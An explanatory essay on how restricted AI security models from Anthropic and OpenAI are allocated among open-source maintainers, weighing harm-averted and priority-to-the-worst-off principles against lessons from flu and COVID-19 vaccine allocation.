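# Who should get restricted AI security tools first: fair allocation among open-source maintainers

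## Restricted AI security tools and the maintainers who want them

Restricted AI security tools are AI models, or less filtered versions of them, available only to approved users, because the abilities that help a defender repair software can also help an attacker break into it. Two American AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have run access programmes for these models since early 2026. Large technology firms, banks and government bodies were among the first users. The maintainers of open-source software, the free and shared code inside most of the world's computer systems, also have a strong claim to access, but many are volunteers with little time to pursue it. Neither company gives everyone access to every tool at once, so somebody has to decide who gets it first.

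### Open-source software and its flaws

Open-source software is software whose source code, the text programmers write, anyone may read, copy, change and share under the terms of a licence. Most projects welcome suggestions from outsiders, but only a maintainer, a person or team with authority to accept changes and publish releases, can make a change official. An outsider with an excellent tool may find a flaw and even write the repair, but ordinary users will normally not receive it until a maintainer reviews it, accepts it and publishes a new version.

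Programmers seldom write everything themselves. An online shop may rely on a package that handles payments, which relies on another that reads dates. Each package that a program needs to work is one of its dependencies. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), innumerable pieces of software use FFmpeg, a project that encodes and decodes video. A mistake in FFmpeg can become a mistake in all of them, including products whose buyers have never heard of it.

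A vulnerability is a software mistake that an attacker can use, for instance, to crash a machine, read private data or take control. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know about. A patch is a change that removes the flaw. After someone finds a flaw, somebody has to confirm that it is real and tell the maintainer, who writes or checks a patch and releases it. Everyone who runs the software then has to install the patch. Releasing it can also reveal the flaw to attackers, since anyone can compare the new code with the old and work out what was wrong.

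Security researchers therefore usually practise coordinated disclosure: they report a flaw privately and withhold the details until a fix is ready. Often everyone who knows of the flaw agrees to keep it secret for a period called an embargo. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a typical case. OpenAI's researchers used a security model called GPT-5.6-Cyber to study V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. They found that V8's compiler sometimes skipped a safety check when it converted values to integers, so an undefined value became an unexpectedly large number. If a program used that number as a position in a list, an attacker could read or overwrite memory belonging to other objects. The model also found a second flaw, which offered a way out of the sandbox around that memory. The researchers validated the findings and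 reported them to Google, which fixed the compiler flaw and listed it in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-15903. Google employs people to handle such reports, but a volunteer maintainer may only get to them after work.

### Why one model serves attack and defence

Attackers and defenders do mostly the same work. Both read code to find flaws and then try to trigger them. Defenders often go on to write a working exploit because that is the surest proof that a flaw is real, while attackers want the exploit for use. Their work differs only at the end, when the defender writes a patch and the attacker picks a target. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that either might make. With open source, the word "my" doesn't help distinguish them, since everybody has access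 to the code.

This overlap mattered less while the necessary skill was rare. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also chained together several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. Anthropic reported these flaws to the maintainers, who patched them. The company concluded that AI models could now find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most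 skilled humans.

Developers usually try to prevent misuse by training a model to refuse harmful requests and adding classifiers, separate programs that monitor traffic and block what looks dangerous. Because a classifier can't detect a user's intention from the request alone, it also blocks legitimate work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's generally available models carry safeguards that "block most cyber work". To avoid this, a developer can loosen the filter for people it has vetted.

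Differential access is the general policy of shaping who can use AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. It mostly takes the form of staged release, in which a developer gives a capability to some groups before others, on a schedule or as conditions are met. This is meant to give defenders a head start, which is the time between their getting a capability and attackers getting an equivalent one. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that it would be only 6 to 12 months before many other companies had models of the same class, possibly without safeguards.

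### How access has widened since February 2026

OpenAI moved first, starting a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February. The pilot eased the filters on GPT-5.3-Codex for users who verified their identity, and a separate invitation-only programme served security teams that needed something more permissive. In April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) listed seventeen organisations that had signed up. Eight were banks or asset managers, and the rest were technology and security companies. None was an open-source foundation, although OpenAI gave usage credits to four security firms, including Socket and Semgrep, which work on software supply chain security.

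Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, started on 7 April with twelve organisations, including Anthropic itself. The others were four technology giants (Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon's cloud business), three makers of chips or network equipment (NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco), two security companies (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which was the only open-source body. Google also develops frontier models, so the recipients included a rival of Anthropic. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software, and they could scan open-source code as well as their own. It directed individual maintainers to a separate scheme, Claude for Open Source, and said that it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available.

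Demand for access far exceeded supply. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported on 9 June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. A week earlier, the company had added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. It chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most of them an attack could affect more than 100 million people. About two hundred organisations then had the most advanced tools, but when Anthropic announced the expansion, it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need them.

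A US government directive of 12 June led Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models for all users, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported. On 10 August, OpenAI introduced two levels of access under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue loosens the filters on general-purpose models for defensive work such as reviewing code and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained specifically for security research and exploit development.

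The two access levels, Blue and Red, differ greatly for advanced security work. OpenAI tested its models on requests such as building chains of exploits or bypassing a login. Its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0%. OpenAI built the test from the kind of request that models most often refuse, so it is a poor guide to everyday code review, where Blue may well make more of a difference. But a maintainer who wants to prove that a flaw is exploitable could easily find that Blue access changes little.

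Anthropic meanwhile tried sharing a model's results without giving users direct access to the model. From 21 August, customers on its Enterprise plan could use Claude Security to scan their code with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The company also began working with security vendors to build the model into their tools. Users of such tools get a suggested patch or an alert and never prompt the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that a malicious user can do much less with a finished patch than with a model they can steer.

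In September, OpenAI announced in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) that every verified government entity in the United States, including local and tribal governments, would receive Daybreak Blue. Maintainers have no such blanket approval and must apply individually.

On 6 October Anthropic reorganised its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Until then the program had offered a single level of access to less powerful models. Members of Glasswing move to the highest tier. The table gives the rules as of 2 December 2026, from the program's help page.

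| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, sorting and confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks, exploit development | Organisations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks, at present longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attack tests on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations only | Up to 25 | None |

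### What is still scarce in December 2026

An individual maintainer can now apply for Defense Access with a paid account and proof of identity, and can expect an answer in about two days. Applicants whom Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days. Allowing individuals to apply is a large change from April, when access to Mythos went through about fifty organisations. Defense Access includes Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest restricted model, and covers much of what a maintainer needs, above all confirming whether a reported vulnerability is real.

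The higher tiers are harder for open-source projects to qualify for. Red Team Access is for testing firms and in-house teams whose core work is offensive security, and few open-source projects are such firms or have such teams. A foundation could apply for its projects, but it would have to show that it runs such a team. Specialized Access is narrower still, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

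Individuals also wait longer for new models at OpenAI. Under the rules of 30 November, a person with Daybreak Blue gets loosened filters on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The stronger GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users unless they belong to an organisation with Red approval, and for GPT-6.2 Astra, the current flagship, users need Red itself. Red is open only to organisations, though some individuals hold it by exception. The most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval. OpenAI has both loosened and tightened these rules. In August it described both levels as available to approved individuals, but by late November it was telling individuals that they could not apply for Red.

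The public knows least about who gets each new model first. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a group of testers would get its advanced security abilities first, followed by Daybreak Blue users. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 September that the testers included the US government and companies in the trusted access programme, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any open-source maintainers were among them.

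Early access may soon be worth more. Anthropic's chief executive disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, until its misuse classifiers improve. The classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). That passage leaves open whether approved defenders will get the delayed models before the public does. If they do, each week of the pause will extend the time in which maintainers inside the programme have access to models that those outside it lack.

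Approval does not make usage free. On Anthropic's cheapest paid plan, Pro, the Mythos models run only on credits that the user buys separately. Anthropic set the price of Mythos Preview, once Glasswing's free credits ran out, at $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) that the model reads and $125 per million that it writes. Scanning a large codebase can take a great many tokens. Both companies subsidise some security work, mostly through organisations.

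The last shortage is of people to review applications and check the flaws that the models find. Anthropic's staff are behind on applications for Red Team Access. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and by October the project had helped uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities of all kinds, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). In June, Anthropic was already describing the work of verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck.

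On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) launched OSS Scanner, a service that regularly scans open-source projects with the company's strongest models at no charge. Projects can therefore benefit from a restricted model without having access to it. However, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) explains that the reports go to projects that opt in before any human has reviewed them. Maintainers then have to check the results themselves.

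### Four families of principle

Unlike a dose of vaccine, an AI model isn't used up when one person gets it. Access is scarce because a developer can vet and monitor only so many people, will give away only so much computing, and will accept only so much risk of misuse with each new user. For maintainers who have to wait, the result is much the same as a vaccine shortage, and medicine has a longer history of debating who should wait.

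In 2009 the bioethicists Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel published *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* in The Lancet. They sorted proposed principles for allocating resources such as organs and vaccines into four families, and argued that no single principle is enough. All four families have some counterpart in how Anthropic and OpenAI already grant access, though neither company presents its rules in these terms.

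Treating people equally means giving each person the same chance, by lottery or by first come, first served. Defense Access comes close to this for anyone who passes the checks. Favouring the worst off means first helping those who have least or are in the greatest danger, which is roughly the argument for aiding volunteer-run projects that have no security team. Maximising total benefit means giving each dose or organ where it saves the most lives or years of life. Anthropic followed similar logic when it picked Glasswing partners by how much damage an attack on their code could do. Promoting or rewarding social usefulness means preferring people who will help others, such as nurses in an epidemic, or who have earned priority through past service. OpenAI does something close to the first of these when it considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem".

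## Giving access where it prevents the most harm

When a maintainer gets access to a restricted model, most of the people who benefit are strangers who run the software. This is the strongest reason for ranking applicants by harm averted, the expected damage that giving one more recipient access would prevent. A donated kidney helps the patient who receives it, so whoever allocates kidneys has to be fair between patients. A maintainer is more like a doctor who receives a drug to give to others. Suppose access would let one project protect 100,000 people and another protect 50,000. Choosing the second would leave 50,000 more people unprotected, even though it may seem kinder to that project's maintainer.

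An allocator can estimate harm averted by multiplying three numbers:

*harm averted = people affected × chance of a damaging exploit during the head start × share of that chance which access removes*

The result is the expected number of people spared harm. The hardest part to estimate is the share of the risk that access would remove, because it depends on what would happen without it. A project may have skilled staff who would find the flaw anyway, or an outside firm may already be scanning its code. In an invented example, project A is a web browser with a strong security team, B is a compression library with two maintainers, and C is a small plugin that nobody has ever audited.

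| Project | People affected | Chance of a damaging exploit | Share removed by access | Expected people spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 million | 2% | 10% | 80,000 |
| B | 5 million | 5% | 60% | 150,000 |
| C | 0.5 million | 10% | 80% | 40,000 |

B should get access first because that would prevent the most harm. A has eight times as many users as B and ranks first by both number of users and danger. Without access, the expected number of people harmed is 800,000 for A, 250,000 for B and 50,000 for C. But A's security team already catches most of what the model would find, so giving A access would prevent only a tenth of its expected harm.

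The order is sensitive to the estimates, though. If access removed 19% of A's risk instead of 10%, A would overtake B. A would also rank first if all three projects faced the same chance of an exploit. If computing is scarcer than places, the allocator should divide the number of people spared by the computing each project needs. If scanning B took four times as much computing as scanning C, C would rank above B, with 40,000 people spared per unit of computing against B's 37,500.

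The formula also leaves out the harm that a fix prevents after the head start ends. Anthropic says attacks could become much more frequent once attackers catch up, and a flaw that a maintainer has already fixed will stay fixed. An allocator could count a longer period, but would then have to guess further ahead.

### Protecting the vulnerable or stopping the spread

Epidemiologists have studied a similar problem with vaccines. A vaccine protects the person who gets it and may also protect the people that person would have infected. When doses are scarce, health officials can start with those most likely to die or those most likely to spread the disease.

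In *Optimizing influenza vaccine distribution*, Medlock and Galvani (2009) compared these approaches for pandemic flu. They divided the US population into 17 age groups, estimated who infects whom from contact diaries kept by people in eight European countries, and took death rates from the pandemics of 1918 and 1957. They then found the best allocation for each of five measures: deaths, infections, years of life lost, economic cost, and the value that people in surveys place on avoiding illness and death. In the best allocations, schoolchildren and adults in their thirties came first, because children infect one another at school and bring the virus home to their parents, who pass it on to everyone else.

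Immunising children to protect their grandparents only works with enough vaccine. Segre (2020), in *Vaccination Strategies*, a University of Iowa lecture on the model, estimates that 62 to 63 million doses would stop the epidemic if each case at first leads to 1.4 others. With fewer than about 37 million doses and the death rates of 1957, vaccinating the elderly first minimises deaths, because so few doses can't slow the epidemic enough to protect them indirectly.

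For COVID-19 the answer was often the opposite. In *Model-informed COVID-19 vaccine prioritization strategies by age and serostatus*, Bubar, Reinholt and colleagues (2021) simulated a year of the epidemic under five orders of priority: people under 20, adults aged 20 to 49, all adults, adults over 60, and everyone at once. In their main scenarios the vaccine was 90% effective and reached 0.2% of the population a day. When each case at first led to 1.5 others, starting with the over-60s saved the most lives at every level of supply. When each case at first led to only 1.15 others, starting with people aged 20 to 49 saved more lives, though the gap was small once there was vaccine for more than a quarter of the population. Starting with the 20-to-49 group always kept infections lowest, so the best group to vaccinate first could depend on whether the goal was to reduce infections or deaths.

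Bubar and colleagues also modelled giving doses only to people without antibodies. Using figures from New York City in August 2020, when about 27% of people had antibodies, they found that this reduced infections and deaths considerably further with the same supply. A dose for someone who is already immune is wasted, much like a place for a project whose staff would have found the flaws themselves.

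In software, the vulnerable are the users and organisations that an attack would hurt most, such as hospitals. The nearest thing to a spreader is a package that many other programs rely on, such as FFmpeg. B's five million people should therefore include everyone who uses B inside another product. Counting them requires a dependence graph, a map of which packages need which.

Unlike software flaws, an infection multiplies as it passes from person to person, so vaccinating enough people can stop it altogether. Fixing 90% of packages does nothing to stop an attack on the rest. But repairing one widely used package protects every program that installs the new version, however few other packages are repaired. The argument for starting with widely used packages therefore holds even when there are only a handful of places, whereas the flu model favours the elderly when doses are that scarce.

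The best allocation also depends on timing. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, vaccine arrived late and in batches. In *Optimizing allocation for a delayed influenza vaccination campaign*, Medlock, Meyers and Galvani (2009) found that, to reduce deaths, vaccination should then start with high-risk people, followed by children aged 5 to 17 and then young adults. To reduce hospital admissions, nearly all the vaccine should go to people aged 5 to 44 throughout the campaign. They also found that optimizing each batch separately didn't give the best overall result. AI companies also admit defenders in batches, and one batch changes what the next one needs. If large firms get a model first and use it to find flaws in shared packages, the maintainers of those packages will receive the reports while still waiting for access.

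Allocators still have to choose which goal to pursue. In BioEd Online's *Flu shot guidelines criticized*, Irene Eckstrand, scientific director of the American disease-modelling programme MIDAS, was cautious about applying the flu model to policy because officials have many goals besides halting transmission. An allocator of AI tools will also have to weigh many goals, and will have far less data.

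### Whether maintainers are like health workers

*Evaluation of the United States COVID-19 vaccine allocation strategy* describes how the US plan put health care personnel and residents of long-term care homes first, ahead of other frontline workers and people aged 75 or over. Care-home residents were themselves in great danger. The usual argument for health workers is that a nurse who stays well can treat many patients and is hard to replace in a pandemic. Some people also say society owes health workers something for the risks they take, which is an argument from gratitude and doesn't belong in a calculation of harm averted.

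Maintainers are hard to replace, since only they can make a patch official and a project may have just one or two of them, but they may not need the model to do this. A nurse has to take a vaccine in person, but someone else can run a scan for a maintainer. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a recent pilot in which GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, and its owner Microsoft did this. The companies narrowed thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked reports and sent them privately to six open-source projects. Those maintainers got much of the benefit of a scan without running one.

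The comparison with nurses applies better to maintainers who would use the model to check reports and prepare releases, because the model would speed up work that only they can do. How much the model helps depends on whether they have time to make any repairs.

Giving maintainers extra priority because they are useful to others also risks double counting. A calculation that counted only a nurse's own risk would miss her patients, but the formula already counts the users of a maintainer's software. If an allocator estimates that access for B will spare 150,000 people and then moves B up the list because its maintainers are useful to others, the allocator counts those people twice.

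The extra credit makes more sense for people who would use access to fix code outside their own projects. Examples are a foundation's security team that reviews a hundred small packages, or a volunteer who regularly writes patches for other people's libraries. For these applicants, the allocator should add up the harm they would prevent in every project they are likely to help.

### Reach, consequence and readiness

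The best-developed framework for choosing among defenders comes from a May 2025 report that coined the term "differential access". The report describes three approaches for developers: promoting access to lower-risk capabilities as widely as possible, managing access to riskier ones, and denying the most dangerous ones to all but a few defenders. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) builds on this framework.

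The 2025 report selects those defenders by rating organisations on criticality, meaning how much depends on them, and maturity, meaning how securely and readily they can use AI tools. Organisations that score high on both, such as the makers of operating systems and large cloud companies, are "keystone defenders". They share first priority with critical organisations of low maturity, such as many energy and water operators, which need extra help to use the tools. "Force multipliers", such as independent security researchers, come next because they are less critical but can quickly use a model to help others. They would be among the first to lose access if a model's capabilities increased sharply.

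Criticality corresponds roughly to the number of people affected. Maturity is harder to fit into the formula because it can raise or lower the share removed. An experienced security team can start using a model the day it arrives, but it has less to gain. The framework puts mature and immature critical organisations in the same top group, so it doesn't rank them for the last available place. An allocator using the harm-averted formula at least has to decide between them.

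The framework is hard to apply to volunteer projects. A two-person project with millions of users is critical and immature, so it should be in the top group. But the 2025 report also recommends baseline conditions for access to advanced capabilities, including established oversight of AI use and a track record of resolving security incidents. Unlike a company, two volunteers may have no written procedures to show an auditor. The report opens with a scenario in which a developer gives early access to vetted researchers and open-source developers, which would be difficult to carry out if the developer applied those conditions strictly.

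In 2026 Ee and Kraprayoon distinguished triage by reach, which starts with companies that can protect many customers at once, such as cloud providers and firms that run security for others, from triage by consequence, which starts where an attack would do the most damage, such as water and power systems or parts of the defence industry. They also give weight to software that many sectors share. Their example is LiteLLM, a Python package that many AI agent frameworks depend on. Attackers added code to it that stole passwords and keys from anyone who installed it. The case shows how far an attack on one package can spread, although a model that finds programmers' mistakes wouldn't necessarily have prevented it.

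The formula already accounts for reach through the number of people affected. It leaves out consequence, so someone whose video player crashes counts for as much as someone without running water. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that planners also consider recovery time, since operators may restore a power grid with good fail-safes within hours, while a damaged water plant can take days. An allocator can account for these differences by weighting each person by the severity of the harm. If an attack on C would hurt each of its users four times as badly as an attack on B would hurt B's users, C's 40,000 would count as 160,000 and C would come first.

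### The 100-million-person estimate

Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing in June. For most of them, according to Anthropic, a successful major attack would harm more than 100 million people. That figure measures total exposure, but doesn't account for how likely such an attack is or how much the model would reduce that likelihood.

A new partner with 100 million users might face a 1% chance of a damaging exploit during the head start, and access might remove 5% of that chance. Access would then spare an expected 50,000 people, a third as many as for B, which has a twentieth of the exposure. If the chance were 3% and access removed 30% of it, access would spare an expected 900,000 people, and the partner would easily deserve its place. Anthropic's figure is compatible with both scenarios.

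Estimates of exposure also overlap. Even if just 90 of the 150 organisations reached 100 million people each, the total would be 9 billion, more than the world's population. Many people must therefore depend on several of these organisations, and securing one organisation's code leaves them exposed through the others.

Still, exposure is a sensible first filter. A company with thousands of applicants can't investigate each one in depth, and the number of users is one of the few things it can estimate from outside. Anthropic may also have considered the other factors privately. It consulted existing partners, open-source maintainers and the US government before the expansion, and said it would next prioritise more providers of essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers. But outsiders can't check a judgement that a company doesn't publish. *Demystifying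 the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) similarly argues that the defensive benefits of a closed model can be narrow, impossible for others to reproduce and dependent on the vendor's private decisions about access.

### Whether the rule favours large firms

One objection to ranking by harm averted is that large firms will keep getting access first. A company with 200 million users has 400 times as many as C, and no estimate of the share removed can make up for that, since the share can't exceed 100%. Large firms can also document how many people use their products, while open-source maintainers often don't know who runs their code. Ranking by harm averted will in practice mean ranking by size if user numbers are the only reliable figures.

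Some people would be content with that result. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that the first Glasswing partners' systems are so widely deployed that securing them benefits defenders everywhere. But they also think federal agencies and critical infrastructure should be more involved.

The allocator should count only the harm that one more place prevents. A large firm without access can hire more researchers, pay outsiders to find flaws or buy another company's model, and Google can use its own. According to the 2025 framework, market pressure will probably bring AI tools to keystone defenders eventually, though perhaps too slowly to keep ahead of attackers. A volunteer project without access may have no option but to wait.

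*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides some evidence of how much large firms gain from access. It compares the vulnerabilities published by Glasswing's twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May, mainly with those published by Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. After the launch, the firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, an increase of about 36 a month for each firm. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. But in a second comparison, with 26 large firms outside China, the number of exploited flaws didn't change measurably.

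We would expect a lower share and an unchanged number if the model mostly found flaws that attackers weren't about to use. That would support the reply, since it suggests that access removed only a small part of these firms' immediate risk. But Mosk covers only a few months, and attackers exploit few flaws each month, so he could easily have missed a real reduction. Some of the extra repairs may also prevent later attacks. Mosk reads the results more favourably, as a sign that defenders were finding flaws before attackers did, though he calls the fall in the share suggestive rather than established.

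Other findings in the same paper strengthen the case for giving large firms access first. By late October, attackers had exploited 2.39% of the Glasswing firms' flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026, compared with 1.42% for the 26 other large firms and 1.49% for all remaining vendors outside China. The thirteen Glasswing firms had 221 exploited flaws, and thousands of smaller vendors had 1,265 between them. Attackers seem to prefer widely used products, which casts doubt on the assumption that A faces a lower chance of an exploit than B or C. If all three faced a 5% chance, access for A would spare 200,000 people, and access for B would still spare 150,000. These groups are a rough guide to open source, because the Linux Foundation is among the thirteen and the remaining vendors range from Samsung to people who write website plugins.

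Giving access to large firms may also help everyone else indirectly. Many outside researchers earn money by reporting flaws to large vendors. Mosk found that, after the launch, researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than researchers who had never worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other vendors outside China. Some of the decline may have started before the launch. If researchers did shift to other vendors' code, giving a large firm access also prevents some harm in software made by firms without access. Attackers could also move to less protected code, which would cancel some of the gain.

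A careful estimate of the extra harm that access would prevent therefore favours large firms less than a count of their users does, but it can still put them first. It most favours projects like B, which have millions of users and almost no staff. C comes last because it has so few users, even though access would lower the risk to each of them by 8 percentage points, compared with 3 points for B's users and 0.2 for A's.

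## Giving priority to maintainers with the fewest resources

Ranking projects by harm averted puts project C last. Anyone who finds this unfair may favor priority to the worst off, the principle that a benefit counts for more when it goes to those who have least.

Suppose only one more maintainer can get access to a restricted model, which would save a paid security team ten hours a week or a lone volunteer six. An allocator who wants the largest total benefit would choose the team. One who gives priority to the worst off would multiply each benefit by a weight that is larger for people who start with less. If the volunteer's hours count double, they come to twelve and the volunteer gets access, but if they count one and a half times, they come to nine and the team still does. A stricter version of the principle requires helping the worst off first however small the gain, so the volunteer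 would get access even if it saved them only ten minutes and the team ten hours.

The philosopher Derek Parfit explained how this differs from a belief in equality in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*. An egalitarian objects to the gap between the team and the volunteer, so they must see cancelling the team's access as an improvement in at least one respect, because it closes the gap even though the volunteer gains nothing. Someone who believes in priority sees no improvement. The difference matters because an AI company can always treat defenders equally by giving the model to none of them.

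### The case for helping volunteers first

The best argument for putting volunteers first is that they have to do extra work because of a technology they didn't ask for. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week. Some projects now get hundreds at once, and each may take two to eight hours that nobody has set aside. A hundred reports would therefore take one person between five and twenty weeks of full-time work. A company can hire someone to do it. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* points out that many maintainers can't afford to run AI bug-finding systems themselves, but still have to deal with what other people's systems find. A developer that equips well-funded organisations first adds to this work,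 and arguably owes something to the people who have to do it.

Volunteers often have no alternative, and people also give this as a reason to put them first. But the harm-averted formula already accounts for it, which is why B came out ahead of A. Priority to the worst off has to add a further rule that when two applicants would prevent equal or nearly equal harm, the one with fewer resources should go first.

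Volunteers who are turned away may also have more options than the argument implies. In April, CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), written for the cloud software projects the foundation hosts, warned that AI companies would not admit every project to their restricted models. It advised maintainers to start scanning with ordinary commercial models, which had worked well for its own contributors. A maintainer who can pay for a commercial model but is refused a restricted one loses only the difference in capability between the two.

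### How vaccine planners made room for disadvantage

In 2020, vaccine planners had to decide how much disadvantage should count. The *Framework for Equitable Allocation of COVID-19 Vaccine*, published that October by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, divided the population into four phases. The first phase began with high-risk health workers and first responders, followed by people with serious underlying conditions and older people in crowded housing. The second phase included teachers, many other essential workers and the remaining older people. The third included most children and young adults, and the fourth included everyone else.

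Risk and occupation mostly determined a person's phase, but within each phase the framework recommended that states favour neighbourhoods with high scores on the Social Vulnerability Index. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention built this index from 15 census measures, such as poverty, crowded housing and households without a car. A teacher in a poor district would therefore come before a teacher in a rich one, but a healthy 25-year-old in the poor district would usually come after both.

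The World Health Organization's immunisation advisers (SAGE) published a values framework in September 2020. Its six principles were human well-being, equal respect, global equity, national equity, reciprocity and legitimacy. National equity meant attending to groups that bear a heavier burden because of social conditions, geography or biology. The framework didn't rank any groups, a task SAGE left to a later document.

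Sharing vaccines between countries raised the same problem on a larger scale. COVAX, an international scheme for buying and distributing COVID-19 vaccines, planned to supply participating countries in proportion to population until each had enough for 20% of its people. After that, it would consider how badly the virus threatened each country.

Ezekiel Emanuel, Govind Persad and colleagues criticised this plan in *An ethical framework for global vaccine allocation* (Science, September 2020). They argued that giving countries equal shares fails to account for differences in need, since a country with hardly any cases would get as much vaccine per person as one with thousands of deaths. Their alternative, the Fair Priority Model, gives doses first to the countries where each dose would prevent the most years of life lost, then to those where it would do most to reduce poverty and economic damage,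 and finally to those with the highest transmission.

The model gives some priority to the worst off by counting years of life, which favours people who would otherwise die young. It also uses one standard life expectancy for all countries, so a death at 30 counts for as much in Malawi as in Japan. An allocator of AI tools who weights people by the severity of the harm does something similar.

### What became of the plans

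COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021. It delivered its billionth dose in January 2022 and had delivered nearly two billion when it closed at the end of 2023. Rich countries had bought much of the early supply directly from manufacturers, and India halted exports from COVAX's main supplier in the spring of 2021.

Sharing vaccines by population made the shortage worse for the poorest countries. The Associated Press reported that in June 2021 COVAX sent about 530,000 doses to Britain, which had bought plenty of its own, and less than half as many to all of Africa. For its October round, COVAX switched to supplying only countries with few other sources of vaccine. Many of the doses poor countries then received were donations close to expiry. According to UNICEF, governments turned down more than 100 million doses in December 2021, mainly because they would soon expire.

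Gavi, the vaccine alliance that helped run COVAX, estimated that by the end of COVAX two-dose coverage was 57% in the lower-income countries it supported, compared with 67% worldwide. Gavi also estimated that COVAX had prevented 2.7 million deaths in those countries. The delays are weak evidence against giving priority to the worst off, because COVAX began with equal shares and never controlled most of the world's supply. AI companies' programmes are limited in a similar way, because if one company puts volunteers first, large firms can still pay for another developer's model.

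Vulnerable areas of the United States fell behind early. By 1 March 2021, vaccination coverage was 13.8% in the most vulnerable counties and 15.8% in the least vulnerable, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. That month, California set aside 40% of its doses for the quarter of the state that scored worst on a state index. Hoover and colleagues, writing in Health Affairs in 2024, estimated that the policy raised vaccination rates in those areas by 28.4% and prevented 679 deaths and about 10,200 hospital admissions there. Those benefits are substantial, but judging the policy would also require an estimate of how many people died elsewhere because they waited longer.

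### Poor maintainers or poor users

The person who gets a vaccine is usually also the one whose disadvantage counts, but with software the maintainer gets the tool and the disadvantage that counts is the users'. Suppose project D is a date-handling library with one unpaid maintainer, and its users are mostly customers of banks and airlines with large security teams. Project E is a patient-records system with five paid developers, used by rural clinics that have no technical staff. Giving either project access would spare 50,000 people harm.

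| What the allocator counts | D | E | Who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm averted only | 50,000 | 50,000 | Tie |
| Double weight if the maintainers are unpaid | 100,000 | 50,000 | D |
| Double weight if the users' services lack security staff | 50,000 | 100,000 | E |

An allocator who applied both weights would be back to a tie.

The weight for users is easier to defend. Priority to the worst off gives extra weight to benefits for people who have little, and the 50,000 people spared are users. Doubling D's score because its maintainer is unpaid gives that extra weight to airline passengers, who have no claim to it. The maintainer also benefits, perhaps by getting some evenings back, but that benefit is tiny compared with sparing 50,000 people. A maintainer's claim to go first has to rest mainly on fairness, because volunteers are carrying burdens that others created.

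The weight for users can also leave more people unprotected. If access for E would protect only 30,000 people, double weight would raise its score to 60,000 and E would still go first, even though putting D first would protect 20,000 more people. An allocator should be willing to defend that difference before choosing the weight.

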